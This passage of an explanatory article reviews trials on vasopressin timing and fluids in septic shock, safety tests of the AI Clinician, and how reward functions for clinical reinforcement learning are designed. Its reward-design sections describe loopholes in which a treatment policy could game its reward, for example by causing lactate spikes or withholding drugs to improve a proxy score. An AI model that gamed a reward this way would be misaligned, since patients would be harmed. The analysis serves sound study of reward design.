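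The published percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 patients treated according to protocol never reached 0.25 and never received vasopressin. They counted as correctly treated largely because their shock was milder. The difference persisted after adjustment for SOFA score and the total dose of heart and blood pressure drugs, but de Nadal acknowledges that confounding by indication could remain. OVISS used a stronger method, adjusting for hourly changes in patients' condition, but it can't adjust for factors missing from the records.

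### VASSPR tests early against late

Before OVISS, the main randomized evidence on vasopressin came from VASST, a trial that compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus vasopressin. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that 39.3% of patients died within 28 days on norepinephrine alone and 35.4% with added vasopressin, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients on no more than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute seemed to benefit. For a 70 kg person, that is about 0.21 µg/kg/min, close to the median dose at which the OVISS rule recommends starting vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup in support of their rule, but also report that the difference in benefit between these patients and those with more severe shock was not statistically significant (P = 0.10).

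VASSPR (Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic) directly compared earlier and later use of vasopressin in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy, and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other. The team randomly assigned each hospital's first strategy, and the hospital then switched strategies every month. Patients stayed on the strategy their hospital was using when they entered the trial.

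The hospitals built the threshold into their electronic orders, and a pop-up alert offered the vasopressin order to doctors who had prescribed another vasopressor without it. Doctors could still choose a different threshold or leave vasopressin out. The trial had no exclusion criteria beyond its entry requirements, so it could include patients with treatment limits. Because the strategy was assigned at random, those patients should be about equally common in both groups and should not bias the comparison as they can in studies of patient records.

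The VASSPR trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025, and *JAMA* published the results in 2026. The researchers found no significant difference over 28 days in survival, time out of hospital or other measures of recovery, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes. OVISS had linked its rule to much less need for kidney support, and VASSPR's main secondary outcome was days without kidney support.

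Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common in patients who received vasopressin early. The researchers judged that this did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter to patients. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's shock worsens before starting an expensive drug that the patient may not need.

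Larger trials can detect smaller differences, so a finding of no significant difference is more informative when the trial is large. Peltan and colleagues had planned for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. With 3,959 patients, the detectable difference shrinks to roughly four percentage points.

In the planning data, about 70% of patients reached a dose of 0.1, and the team expected 40% of those to die under the later strategy. As a rough comparison, OVISS's odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to about 35%, reducing mortality across the whole trial by 3.5 percentage points. VASSPR would have had about a 70% chance of detecting such an effect if doctors always followed the assigned strategy, and a lower chance if they often departed from it. Its result is therefore evidence against a benefit as large as OVISS suggested, but doesn't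 rule one out, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points.

### What remains of the OVISS claim

The broader of the two claims OVISS supports is that doctors should start vasopressin earlier and in more patients. The VASSPR trial is much better evidence on this than the records are, and it found no benefit. Its two thresholds for starting vasopressin, 0.1 and 0.4, lie on either side of the rule's median of 0.20, and the higher one is close to the doctors' median of 0.37. If starting at 0.1 instead of 0.4 makes no difference on average, moving the typical start from 0.37 to 0.20 probably makes little difference either.

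The narrower claim is that the learned rule finds the right hour to start vasopressin for each patient. VASSPR did not test this, because it applied one threshold to everyone in a given month. Suppose early vasopressin saves some patients and kills an equal number whose hearts are already weak. Mortality would be the same under both strategies, but a program that could tell these patients apart would save lives.

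That possibility is hard to reconcile with how rarely the rule withholds vasopressin. The rule would give the drug to 87% of patients on norepinephrine, while only about 70% reached even the lower threshold in VASSPR's planning data, although the two groups of patients are not identical. A rule that treats nearly everyone can help only a little by withholding the drug from patients who should not get it. Most of its benefit would have to come from timing, and the effect of timing would have to vary a lot between patients.

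Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with three simple ones, and treatment that agreed with any of the simple rules was associated with more deaths. But two of these required signs of severe shock (a lactate above 4 or a norepinephrine dose above 0.7), and the third required a delay of at least 12 hours. None resembled the threshold of 0.1, so the comparison doesn't show that the learned rule outperforms a simple early one.

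A trial could settle this by alternating hospitals between the learned rule and a fixed threshold, much as VASSPR alternated between two thresholds. The program would have to read the patient's record every hour and update the order, but the method of assigning patients could stay the same. *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)* will compare an early combination of several vasopressors with stepwise treatment, in which vasopressin starts at a norepinephrine dose between 0.25 and 0.5. It will add evidence on early treatment but won't test a learned rule either.

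### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician differed from usual practice mainly by recommending less fluid and more vasopressor. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports ARISE FLUIDS, a trial that tested this kind of strategy in the first day of treatment at 51 hospitals in three countries. The trial enrolled emergency department patients whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid.

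In one group, doctors stopped giving fluid to raise blood pressure and started a vasopressor at once, with extra volumes of 250 mL if the patient needed them. In the other, they gave as much as another litre of fluid within an hour, then 500 mL at a time, and added a vasopressor only if fluid was not enough. The analysis included 963 patients.

| | Early vasopressors | More fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
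| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 76.5% | 67.8% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, to day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died by day 28 | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Died by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The doctors clearly treated the two groups differently, but the main outcome, days alive and out of hospital, was the same. Slightly more patients died with early vasopressors, though chance could easily explain the difference (90-day risk ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54). Peake and colleagues note that their result agrees with CLOVERS, which also found no survival benefit from restricting fluid.

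This result casts doubt on the AI Clinician's estimated benefit, which implied that almost every patient would have survived. The trial's confidence interval allows a reduction in deaths of at most about 15%, or roughly two fewer deaths per hundred patients. The comparison isn't exact, because the trial covered only the first 24 hours and assigned the same strategy to a whole group, while the AI Clinician adjusts doses to the patient's state. But if the AI Clinician's benefit came mostly from its general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor, the trial should have shown some of it.

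The program could still be right about individual patients even if its average advice doesn't help. Peake and colleagues looked for differences by age, sex, lactate, severity of illness, source of infection and the amount of fluid given before the trial, and found no group in which one strategy was clearly better. That is mildly discouraging for personalizing the choice, but the subgroups were small, and a policy based on 48 variables might detect patterns that no single variable reveals.

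The trial also shows how a mortality-only reward would rank one treatment above another on very little evidence. With the AI Clinician's rewards and no discount, the observed 90-day deaths translate to about 67 points for early vasopressors and 71 for more fluid. A program that ignored the uncertainty in these figures would recommend more fluid, although the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points. It would give no weight to the extra cases of fluid in the lungs among patients given more fluid, or to the extra intensive care admissions among those given early vasopressors. The two strategies differed most on these outcomes, and a patient or a hospital short of beds might reasonably care about them. The difference in lung fluid may partly reflect how cases were reported, since doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving.

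Patients with limits on their care could not enter ARISE FLUIDS, and Peake and colleagues say doctors excluded a sizeable share of patients for this reason. The results therefore apply to people who had accepted full treatment. They are of little use in judging a program's recommendation to give a higher dose of norepinephrine to a frail patient who has refused resuscitation.

### The AI Clinician in safety tests and simulated wards

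Published tests of the AI Clinician itself have used past records and simulated patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used the literature and expert opinion to define four hazards in sepsis treatment. They counted how often the AI Clinician and the doctors in MIMIC-III made each kind of hazardous decision. The AI Clinician made fewer of three kinds, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant.

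The team then changed the reward to satisfy its safety constraints and retrained the program. The new version was safer by the same test, with no loss in estimated performance. Its reward was no longer based on mortality alone, which suggests that the designers saw a use for including other factors.

A test of this kind can detect only the hazards on its list. The bypass patient whom Ji and colleagues described was in a state with mostly normal measurements. A safety check may not flag an unnecessary dose for a fairly healthy patient, although the dose can still do harm.

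In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe two drugs for patients described on a computer screen. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple explanation of which measurements had influenced it. The AI recommendations shifted the doctors' doses significantly, and adding the explanation did not increase the effect. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations did not predict whether the explanations influenced them.

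The same research group later ran a study in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a patient chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues report that doctors rejected 92% of deliberately unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses showed that doctors looked longer at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but no longer at the explanations beside it, and that they did not go back to the chart or the monitor to work out what was wrong.

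This supports the designers' view that a doctor can act as a safeguard, at least against doses that are plainly wrong. However, doctors in an experiment may be more alert than doctors at the end of a night shift, and these doctors knew they were being watched. A recommendation can also be wrong for a patient without looking dangerous. If a man would rather avoid a long stay in intensive care, his doctor can't tell from a standard dose of norepinephrine that the program didn't account for his wishes, and the explanations in these experiments covered patients' measurements, not their goals.

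## Rewards that count more than survival

The AI Clinician's designers added safety constraints to its reward, and other researchers have moved further from rewarding survival alone. Some reward better laboratory results, shorter treatment or a fuller recovery, and one group leaves death out of the reward. For each of these rewards, someone has to choose how much one outcome counts relative to another.

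### Points for SOFA and lactate

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, gave +15 at the end of the record if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. At each earlier step they added an intermediate reward:

$$r_t = -0.025\,\mathbb{1}\big[S_{t+1}=S_t>0\big]\;-\;0.125\,(S_{t+1}-S_t)\;-\;2\tanh(L_{t+1}-L_t)$$

*S* is the SOFA score and *L* is lactate. The first term subtracts 0.025 points if the SOFA score is above zero and hasn't changed. The second adds points when the score falls and subtracts them when it rises, and the third does the same for lactate. Tanh flattens large changes, so lactate can never add or subtract more than 2 points in one step.

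The woman with pneumonia in the invented example would earn 1.58 points after step 1, when her lactate fell from 4.2 to 3.1 and her SOFA score stayed at 6. After step 2 she would earn 1.18, because her lactate fell again but her SOFA score rose to 8.

The researchers chose the three constants after trying several, and said they wanted to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the final one. They did not ask how much a change in lactate matters to a patient compared with a failing organ. With these constants, a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate earns the same reward as a 12-point fall in SOFA score, which is the difference between three completely failed organ systems and three normal ones.

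The flattening also creates a loophole. If a patient's lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the penalty is 2.0 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the rewards add up to 6.1. Lactate is back where it started, but the total reward has risen by about 4 points, more than a quarter of the reward for survival. A policy that caused such spikes could therefore increase its total reward. Nobody has shown that a sepsis policy does this. It would need a treatment that reliably raises lactate for a while, though epinephrine does raise lactate by itself.

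SOFA has a different problem in that the score depends partly on the treatment. In the original version, low blood pressure without drugs scores 1 point for circulation. Norepinephrine scores 3 points at any dose up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 points above that, even if it has brought the pressure back to normal. Starting the drug therefore looks like deterioration, and stopping it looks like recovery. The effect is small in Raghu's formula, where a two-point rise in SOFA lowers the reward by only 0.25, but it matters much more in rewards based on SOFA alone.

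Changing the constants can change the result. OVISS, whose reward also combined death with SOFA and lactate, was no longer significantly associated with survival when all parts of the reward had equal weight.

### Points for a lower predicted risk

A statistical model can choose the weights instead. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* first trained a neural network to predict death from a patient's current measurements. If *f* is the predicted risk before a step and *f*′ the risk after it, the reward is

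$$r = \log\frac{f}{1-f} - \log\frac{f'}{1-f'}$$

This is the fall in the log-odds of death. The team used log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range.

When the reward is based on log-odds, the same change in risk earns more if the risk is near zero. Lowering a patient's risk of death from 50% to 40% earns 0.41 points, and lowering it from 6% to 4% earns 0.43. A program that can do only one of these will choose the second, although the first saves five times as many lives and would earn five times as much under a survival reward.

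The total reward is also hard to translate into lives saved. The paper estimates a value of 3.76 for the doctors' treatment and 5.72 for its best policy. Ignoring discounting, a fall of 5.72 in the log-odds of death would take a patient's predicted risk from 50% to 0.3%.

The reward can be only as good as the predictor, which was right 73.1% of the time on test data. The predictor's inputs include the vasopressor dose. Since sicker patients get more of the drug, the predictor may associate a lower dose with lower risk. The program would then be rewarded for stopping the drug, as it can be with SOFA.

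### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

There is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. It is called potential-based shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it works. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds at each step

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When the program adds these up over a record of *T* steps, with the usual discounting, everything in the middle cancels:

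$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 at the end of every record, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. That number depends on the patient's initial condition, not on any treatment, so it changes every policy's value by the same amount.

Suppose the potential is the negative of the SOFA score and there is no discount. For the woman with pneumonia, the potential starts at −6, stays at −6, drops to −8 when she goes on norepinephrine, and ends at 0. Her extra rewards are 0, −2 and +8, which add up to 6. Any other patient who starts with a SOFA score of 6 gets the same total. The final reward restores the 2 points she lost for starting norepinephrine, so the flaw in SOFA doesn't change her total.

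Neither of the two rewards described above meets these conditions. Raghu's lactate term doesn't cancel, as the spike shows. His SOFA term nearly does, but nothing restores the lost points at the end, so the penalty remains if a patient's record stops while she is on norepinephrine. The log-odds reward isn't added to a separate survival reward, so there is no original best policy for it to preserve.

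Designers use shaping because it may help a program find a good policy sooner, so even correct shaping can change what the program learns from limited data. In theory, though, the best policy stays the same. If the original reward counts only death, the best policy under a correctly shaped version still gives no weight to disability or a patient's wishes. Shaping can give them weight only if the designer deliberately breaks the theorem's conditions.

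Most intermediate rewards in sepsis work are proxies for death. Researchers use SOFA, lactate and predicted risk because they track mortality and are available early. None of them accounts for whether a patient would accept a month of intensive care.

### medR takes death out of the reward

*medR* breaks the conditions on purpose. Its reward is a difference in potential minus a cost for the dose:

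$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

The potential scores how close the patient's measurements are to normal, and *C* rises with the dose. If two treatments lead to the same measurements in the same time, the program should choose the one with less drug. The reward contains no term for death. The team argues that death is a noisy signal to learn from, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. The team uses death afterwards to judge candidate rewards.

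A language model receives statistics about the data and picks the measurements that matter, and clinicians then check its choices. For sepsis, these were SOFA, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), lactate, urine output, blood pressure and heart rate. The model then writes 20 candidate reward functions as code. An algorithm compares them on three scores: how well the total reward tracks survival and a stable SOFA score, how little it relies on old measurements, and how well it tracks improvement achieved with low doses. The algorithm selects the candidate closest to the best result on all three.

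The dose penalty accounts for the burden of treatment, which a mortality-only reward leaves out. But the size of the penalty comes from the language model. In the paper's sample sepsis reward, the potential ranges from 0 to 1, and giving both drugs at their top doses subtracts 0.5 per hour. Two hours at those doses would cancel out the largest improvement a patient could make. The learning method keeps the policy near doctors' usual choices, which should prevent the worst consequences.

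Leaving out death can also make the reward rank a patient who dies early above one who survives and improves. The printed reward halves the potential every 48 hours, to discourage long stays in intensive care, and also discounts it by 1% an hour. Suppose two patients start in the same condition. One dies at hour 24 with a potential of 0.3 before these reductions, and the other is alive and much better at hour 72, with 0.7. After the reductions, the first patient's final potential is worth 0.17 and the second's is worth 0.12, even before the formula subtracts the survivor's extra doses.

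The selection step should reject rewards that often behave this way, and the chosen sepsis reward had a correlation of 0.68 with the measure of survival and stability. But that measure is also flawed. As printed, it counts the share of time that the SOFA score stays within 2 points of its starting value, so a patient loses credit for improving from 10 to 4 as well as for worsening from 4 to 10.

*medR* compares policies trained on different rewards by weighted importance sampling. Higher is better, and all the scores are negative.

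| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilator settings | Dialysis dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' own treatment) | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Survival alone | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Intermediate rewards alone | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Both | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| medR, with GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

For sepsis, the new reward barely beats the intermediate reward, which uses SOFA alone, and their confidence intervals overlap. For dialysis, it matches the reward based on survival alone. It clearly beats all three standard rewards in the table only for ventilator settings.

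The evaluation probably favors the new method anyway. To score all the policies on one scale, the team used a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and sensibly kept that reward out of training. But if it also gives credit for normal measurements and low doses, policies trained on those goals will score higher than a policy trained on survival alone. The survival-only policy's low score therefore doesn't mean that more patients would die under it.

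Two other comparisons have similar weaknesses. One measures how often a policy agrees with doctors in patients who survived. For sepsis, the figures were 27.7% for the new reward, 27.5% for SOFA alone and 25.4% for survival alone. These differences are small, and agreement shows only that a policy resembles what doctors did for patients who were more likely to live. The figures also mean that the policies chose the doctors' exact pair of doses at only about a quarter of the hourly steps, which leaves few good matches for importance sampling. The other comparison uses the same three scores that selected the reward. The team defends this because the scores play no part in training the policy, but a reward selected for doing well on these scores will tend to do well when they are used to test it.

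### Composite outcomes

Trials in intensive care often combine death with time. Ventilator-free days usually count the days up to day 28 on which a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator, and a patient who dies before day 28 gets zero. If a share *m* of patients die and the survivors spend an average of *v* days on a ventilator, the average is

$$\text{VFD} = (1-m)(28-v)$$

Suppose 30% of patients die under one treatment and survivors need 10 days of ventilation. If deaths count as zero, the average over 28 days is 12.6 ventilator-free days. Under a second treatment, 40% die but survivors need only 6 days of ventilation, so the average is 13.2. A program rewarded for ventilator-free days would choose the second treatment, and ten more patients in every hundred would die.

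Using days alive and out of hospital as the reward involves a similar trade-off. Suppose two patients are followed for 90 days. Ines goes home on day 10 and dies on day 50, while Karl goes home on day 50 and is still alive on day 90. Each has 40 days at home, so the reward treats Ines's death and Karl's 40 extra days in hospital as equally bad. Some versions give zero to anyone who dies during the 90 days, so Ines would score the same as a patient who died in the emergency department, despite her 40 days at home with her family.

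The length of follow-up determines how heavily a death counts against days in hospital. Suppose 15 of 100 patients die in hospital under one treatment, and survivors spend 20 days there. Under another, 20 die and survivors spend 15 days there. Over 90 days, the second treatment comes out slightly ahead, averaging 60.0 days alive and out of hospital against 59.5. Its 80 survivors gain 400 days in total, while the five extra deaths remove 350. Over a year, those deaths would remove 1,725 days, and the first treatment would be well ahead. If a researcher picks 90 days because the database stops there, the database's end date sets the weight given to a death.

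A composite outcome can also look unchanged even when its components change. In ARISE FLUIDS, the composite's median was the same in both groups, although slightly more patients died in the early-vasopressor group, perhaps by chance. A median is especially insensitive to such differences because deaths are scored at the bottom of the range, where a few more may not change it.

These outcomes add something patients care about. Time at home is easy to understand, and fewer days on a ventilator mean less suffering. But a day in a nursing home counts as a day out of hospital, even if the patient never wanted to live in a nursing home. The trade-off between survival and these days is also the same for every patient.

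Researchers have used ventilator-free days as a reward mostly in work on mechanical ventilation. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes IntelliLung, whose reward combines ventilator-free days with physiological targets. The *medR* team tested that kind of reward on 2,168 eICU patients and found that it gave too little feedback for efficient training. A composite reward that arrives late has the same credit-assignment problem as a reward based on death.

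A prospective study is under way. Its protocol, *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, defines the primary endpoint as the share of time that clinicians' settings fall within the recommended range. This will measure how far the advice departs from practice, but not whether the recommended settings improve patients' outcomes.

VentPilot, a system for ventilator settings that Lee and colleagues developed on 3,002 adults and published in October 2026, also builds in intensivists' preferences. Among 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital, those whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days, and among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic they had 3.1 more, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

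Azra Bihorac, who wrote that article and works on similar methods, points out that agreement with the program may be more common in patients whose illness was easier to manage. The composite adds a second uncertainty because the total doesn't show whether a gain came from fewer deaths or from less time on ventilation. If survivors have 18 ventilator-free days on average, a gain of 3.1 days could mean 17 fewer deaths per hundred patients. If deaths stayed at 30%, the same gain could mean 4.4 fewer days of ventilation per survivor.

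### Quality-adjusted life years

Decision models in medicine had a reward for living with disability long before the AI Clinician. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where full health is 1 and death is 0:

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_{i} w_i \times \text{years in health state } i$$

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) weight each year of life by the patient's quality of life, so two years at a weight of 0.7 are worth 1.4 QALYs. In *Optimizing the Start Time of Statin Therapy for Patients with Diabetes* (2009), Denton, Kurt and colleagues weighed QALYs against the cost of treatment to choose when to start a cholesterol drug. Their model is a Markov decision process, like the AI Clinician's. Models of this kind usually take the chance of each illness from published studies and the quality weights from surveys.

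In sepsis, the program could receive a terminal reward equal to the QALYs a patient can expect after discharge. Suppose a good recovery brings 20 years at a quality weight of 0.85, or 17 QALYs, and severe disability brings 8 years at 0.5, or 4 QALYs. If death is worth 0 and good recovery 1, severe disability is then worth 0.24. That is less than its quality weight of 0.5 because these patients also die sooner. In the earlier choice between treatments A and B, a patient had to value severe disability above 0.86 to prefer A, so a program trained on this reward would choose B.

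QALYs make the tradeoff between length and quality of life explicit, so a reader can dispute it. But the weights are usually averages of ratings by the general public, as in the EQ-5D, and people who have never been disabled may rate disability differently from people who live with it.

If the reward subtracts a fixed cost for drugs or days in intensive care, the program may withhold treatment from older patients. An 85-year-old has fewer QALYs to gain, so the same cost can outweigh the benefit. Without that cost, halving a patient's remaining years in every state wouldn't change which treatment is best. A hospital would have to decide whether it wants age to affect treatment this way, and many people would object.

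The practical obstacle is a lack of records of life after discharge. Without them, researchers would have to predict survivors' QALYs from other studies, and any errors in those predictions would carry over into the reward.

### Keeping the outcomes apart

A designer can also have the program estimate each outcome separately, instead of combining them, and leave the weighting to the patient. The next table gives invented estimates for four treatments.

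| Treatment | Survival | Average days on a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 12 |
| D | 78.5% | 10 |
| E | 76% | 6 |
| F | 75% | 11 |

In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy developed one way to use such estimates. Their method calculates the best policy for every possible set of weights at once, so nobody has to choose the weights in advance. They demonstrated it on treatments for schizophrenia, with symptoms, weight gain and quality of life as the outcomes.

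Let *k* be the number of percentage points of survival that a patient would give up to avoid one day on a ventilator. The value of each treatment in the table is its survival percentage minus *k* times its days on a ventilator. C is best for anyone with a *k* below 0.67, and E is best for anyone with a *k* above that. A doctor could ask the patient or family about this trade, and would need only a rough answer unless it was close to 0.67.

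F is never best, because E is better on both outcomes. D is never best either, because a patient whose *k* is high enough to prefer D to C would prefer E to both. Yet a patient might reasonably want D if he insists on at least a 78% chance of survival and otherwise wants as little ventilation as possible, a preference that a weighted sum can't express.

Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson's *Set-Valued Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Competing Outcomes* (2014) presents another method, which recommends a set of treatments without requiring weights on the outcomes. They designed it for patients who don't know or can't communicate their preferences, like many people in septic shock. Clinicians say in advance how large a difference in each outcome matters, for example two percentage points of survival or three days of ventilation. The method drops a treatment if another is meaningfully better on one outcome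 and not meaningfully worse on the other.

With those thresholds, F drops out because its survival is close to E's but it needs five more days of ventilation. C, D and E stay because each pair either differs too little to matter or involves a real trade-off. The doctor sees these three options with their estimated outcomes, which is close to what McDougall asked of value-flexible AI.

Offering a set of treatments becomes complicated when there are many decisions. A treatment's value depends on what happens later, when the program will again offer a set, so the method has to consider the different choices a doctor might make from each future set. Two options at each of 18 steps give 262,144 possible sequences. Doctors adjusting norepinephrine every four hours would also tire of choosing from a set each time, so the approach suits larger decisions better, such as whether to start dialysis.

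Separate estimates don't remove confounding. The program must now estimate each dose's effect on ventilation as well as on survival, and a hidden cause could distort both estimates. Showing the outcomes side by side still lets a doctor notice when a small gain in survival comes with much more treatment.

Some sepsis studies keep outcomes separate only during development. Wang and colleagues leave lactate out of MedGym's reward and report it separately as a measure of safety. *medR* compares candidate rewards on three separate scores, but then picks one reward and trains one policy. The trade-offs would already be settled before a doctor saw a recommendation.

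### Learning the reward from what doctors do

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with doctors' choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them. If doctors keep accepting a lower blood pressure to avoid high doses of norepinephrine, the resulting reward function may penalize high doses. Researchers have tried this for sepsis and for ventilator settings.

The method assumes that doctors act almost optimally for their goal. If an exhausted doctor forgets to reduce a dose, the program may infer a preference for high doses. Doctors' choices also don't identify a single reward. Adding a potential-based term to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so even records of perfect decisions can't show whether the doctors' aims included that term.

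In principle, inferred rewards could reflect patients' goals, because doctors sometimes stop treatment when a patient asks them to. But the program's data must include those requests. Otherwise, the inferred rewards may mistakenly favor low doses in patients with very high lactate. Ren and Liao suspected the same mistake in their imitation program.

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, mix a judge's opinion into the reward. Two programs debate which of two treatments is better by pointing to facts in the patient's record, three each. A model of a human judge picks the winner. The policy's reward is then

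$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{clinical}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{debate}}$$

The clinical part of the reward is +15 for survival or −15 for death, plus intermediate rewards based on SOFA. The debate part is worth up to 5 points at every step. The debate part is weighted by λ and the clinical part by 1 − λ. With λ at only 0.25, debates over 18 steps could earn 22.5 points, twice the 11.25 for survival. Sukovic and Radanovic report a trade-off between performance and the judge's approval, and they advise designers to set λ carefully.

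The researchers generated synthetic preferences for the judge by assuming that it would always prefer the doctor's actual treatment to a randomly chosen alternative. No person compared treatments for the study. The judge model identified the doctor's treatment 65% of the time when given randomly chosen facts and nearly 90% of the time when given facts chosen by the debating programs, so debate helped it recognize standard practice. Debate could also help doctors check a program's reasons, but the reward contains no information about what patients want.

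### Learning the reward from clinical notes

Discharge summaries contain more than the columns of numbers do. A summary may describe a patient who went home walking or one who left on permanent dialysis. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used a language model to turn these summaries from MIMIC-IV into a reward. It reads each one and gives the hospital stay a score:

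| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |
| 4 | Survived with significant remaining illness or limitations |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting harm, or left for hospice or with a plan not to escalate treatment |
| 2 | Died after a prolonged or expected decline |
| 1 | Died suddenly or early, with something that doctors might have changed |

The researchers then form pairs of patients with different scores and train a neural network to give the better stay a higher total reward. If *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are the totals for two stays, the model's probability that stay *i* is the better one is

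$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

A difference of 1 between the totals corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Training gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in scores and to summaries with more information about sepsis treatment. The trained network computes a reward at every step from the patient's measurements and doses, without the notes.

This partly corrects the omission, because a survivor with severe brain damage no longer counts the same as one who recovers fully. If the totals rise in equal steps with the scores, and a death with a score of 2 counts as 0, then a score of 3 is worth a third of a good recovery and a score of 4 is worth two thirds. A mortality-only reward gives both scores a value of 1. However, nobody asked patients whether one third is the right value, and a summary written at discharge can't show who will recover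 over the next year.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries themselves. They agreed with the language model almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model applies the scoring scale as a clinician would. But the clinicians used the scale they were given, so their agreement doesn't show that the scale ranks outcomes as patients would.

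Some of its rankings are hard to defend from a patient's point of view. A patient who chooses to leave for a hospice gets a 3, the same score as one who will need a ventilator permanently. If the patient dies in hospital under comfort care while waiting for a hospice bed, the score is 2. A prolonged death from organ failure scores higher than a sudden one. That ranking makes sense for judging the quality of care, because a sudden death may point to a missed chance, but many patients who limit their treatment are trying to avoid a prolonged death.

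Tan and colleagues trained policies on their reward and on three others, using the same learning method. They then measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients with larger gaps did worse. The new policy did about as well as the one trained on mortality alone for deaths in hospital, and it had the strongest association with recovery. When the gap from its recommendations was one standard deviation larger, patients had 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, although the differences were smaller.

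These are dose-gap comparisons of the kind Gottesman's team criticized. They adjust for how ill patients were at the start, but they can still favor a policy that recommends low doses. The most striking result is that patients whose treatment differed from the policy's recommendations received much more fluid and vasopressor, which follows almost automatically when the policy recommends low doses. Tan and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not as proof that the policy is better.

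Confounding can enter even earlier, through the reward. The network takes doses as well as measurements as input and learns which of them went with good stays. In patients with low SOFA scores, it learned to penalize higher doses of both drugs. That may be correct, since people who are not very ill seldom need them. But the penalty may also reflect doctors giving those doses to patients who looked sicker than their measurements indicated. Confounding can then distort the goal itself, whereas with a reward for survival it affects only the estimate of what each dose does, because survival is a recorded fact.

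The preferences in these systems come from doctors' actions, doctors' notes, or scales that researchers wrote for a language model. The mathematics would work just as well with comparisons made by patients. Sepsis survivors could read descriptions of two hospital stays and say which they would rather have had, and relatives could answer for patients who died. A single reward learned from all these answers would reflect the average patient's preferences, so a doctor would still need to ask each patient, or someone who knows them, what they want.
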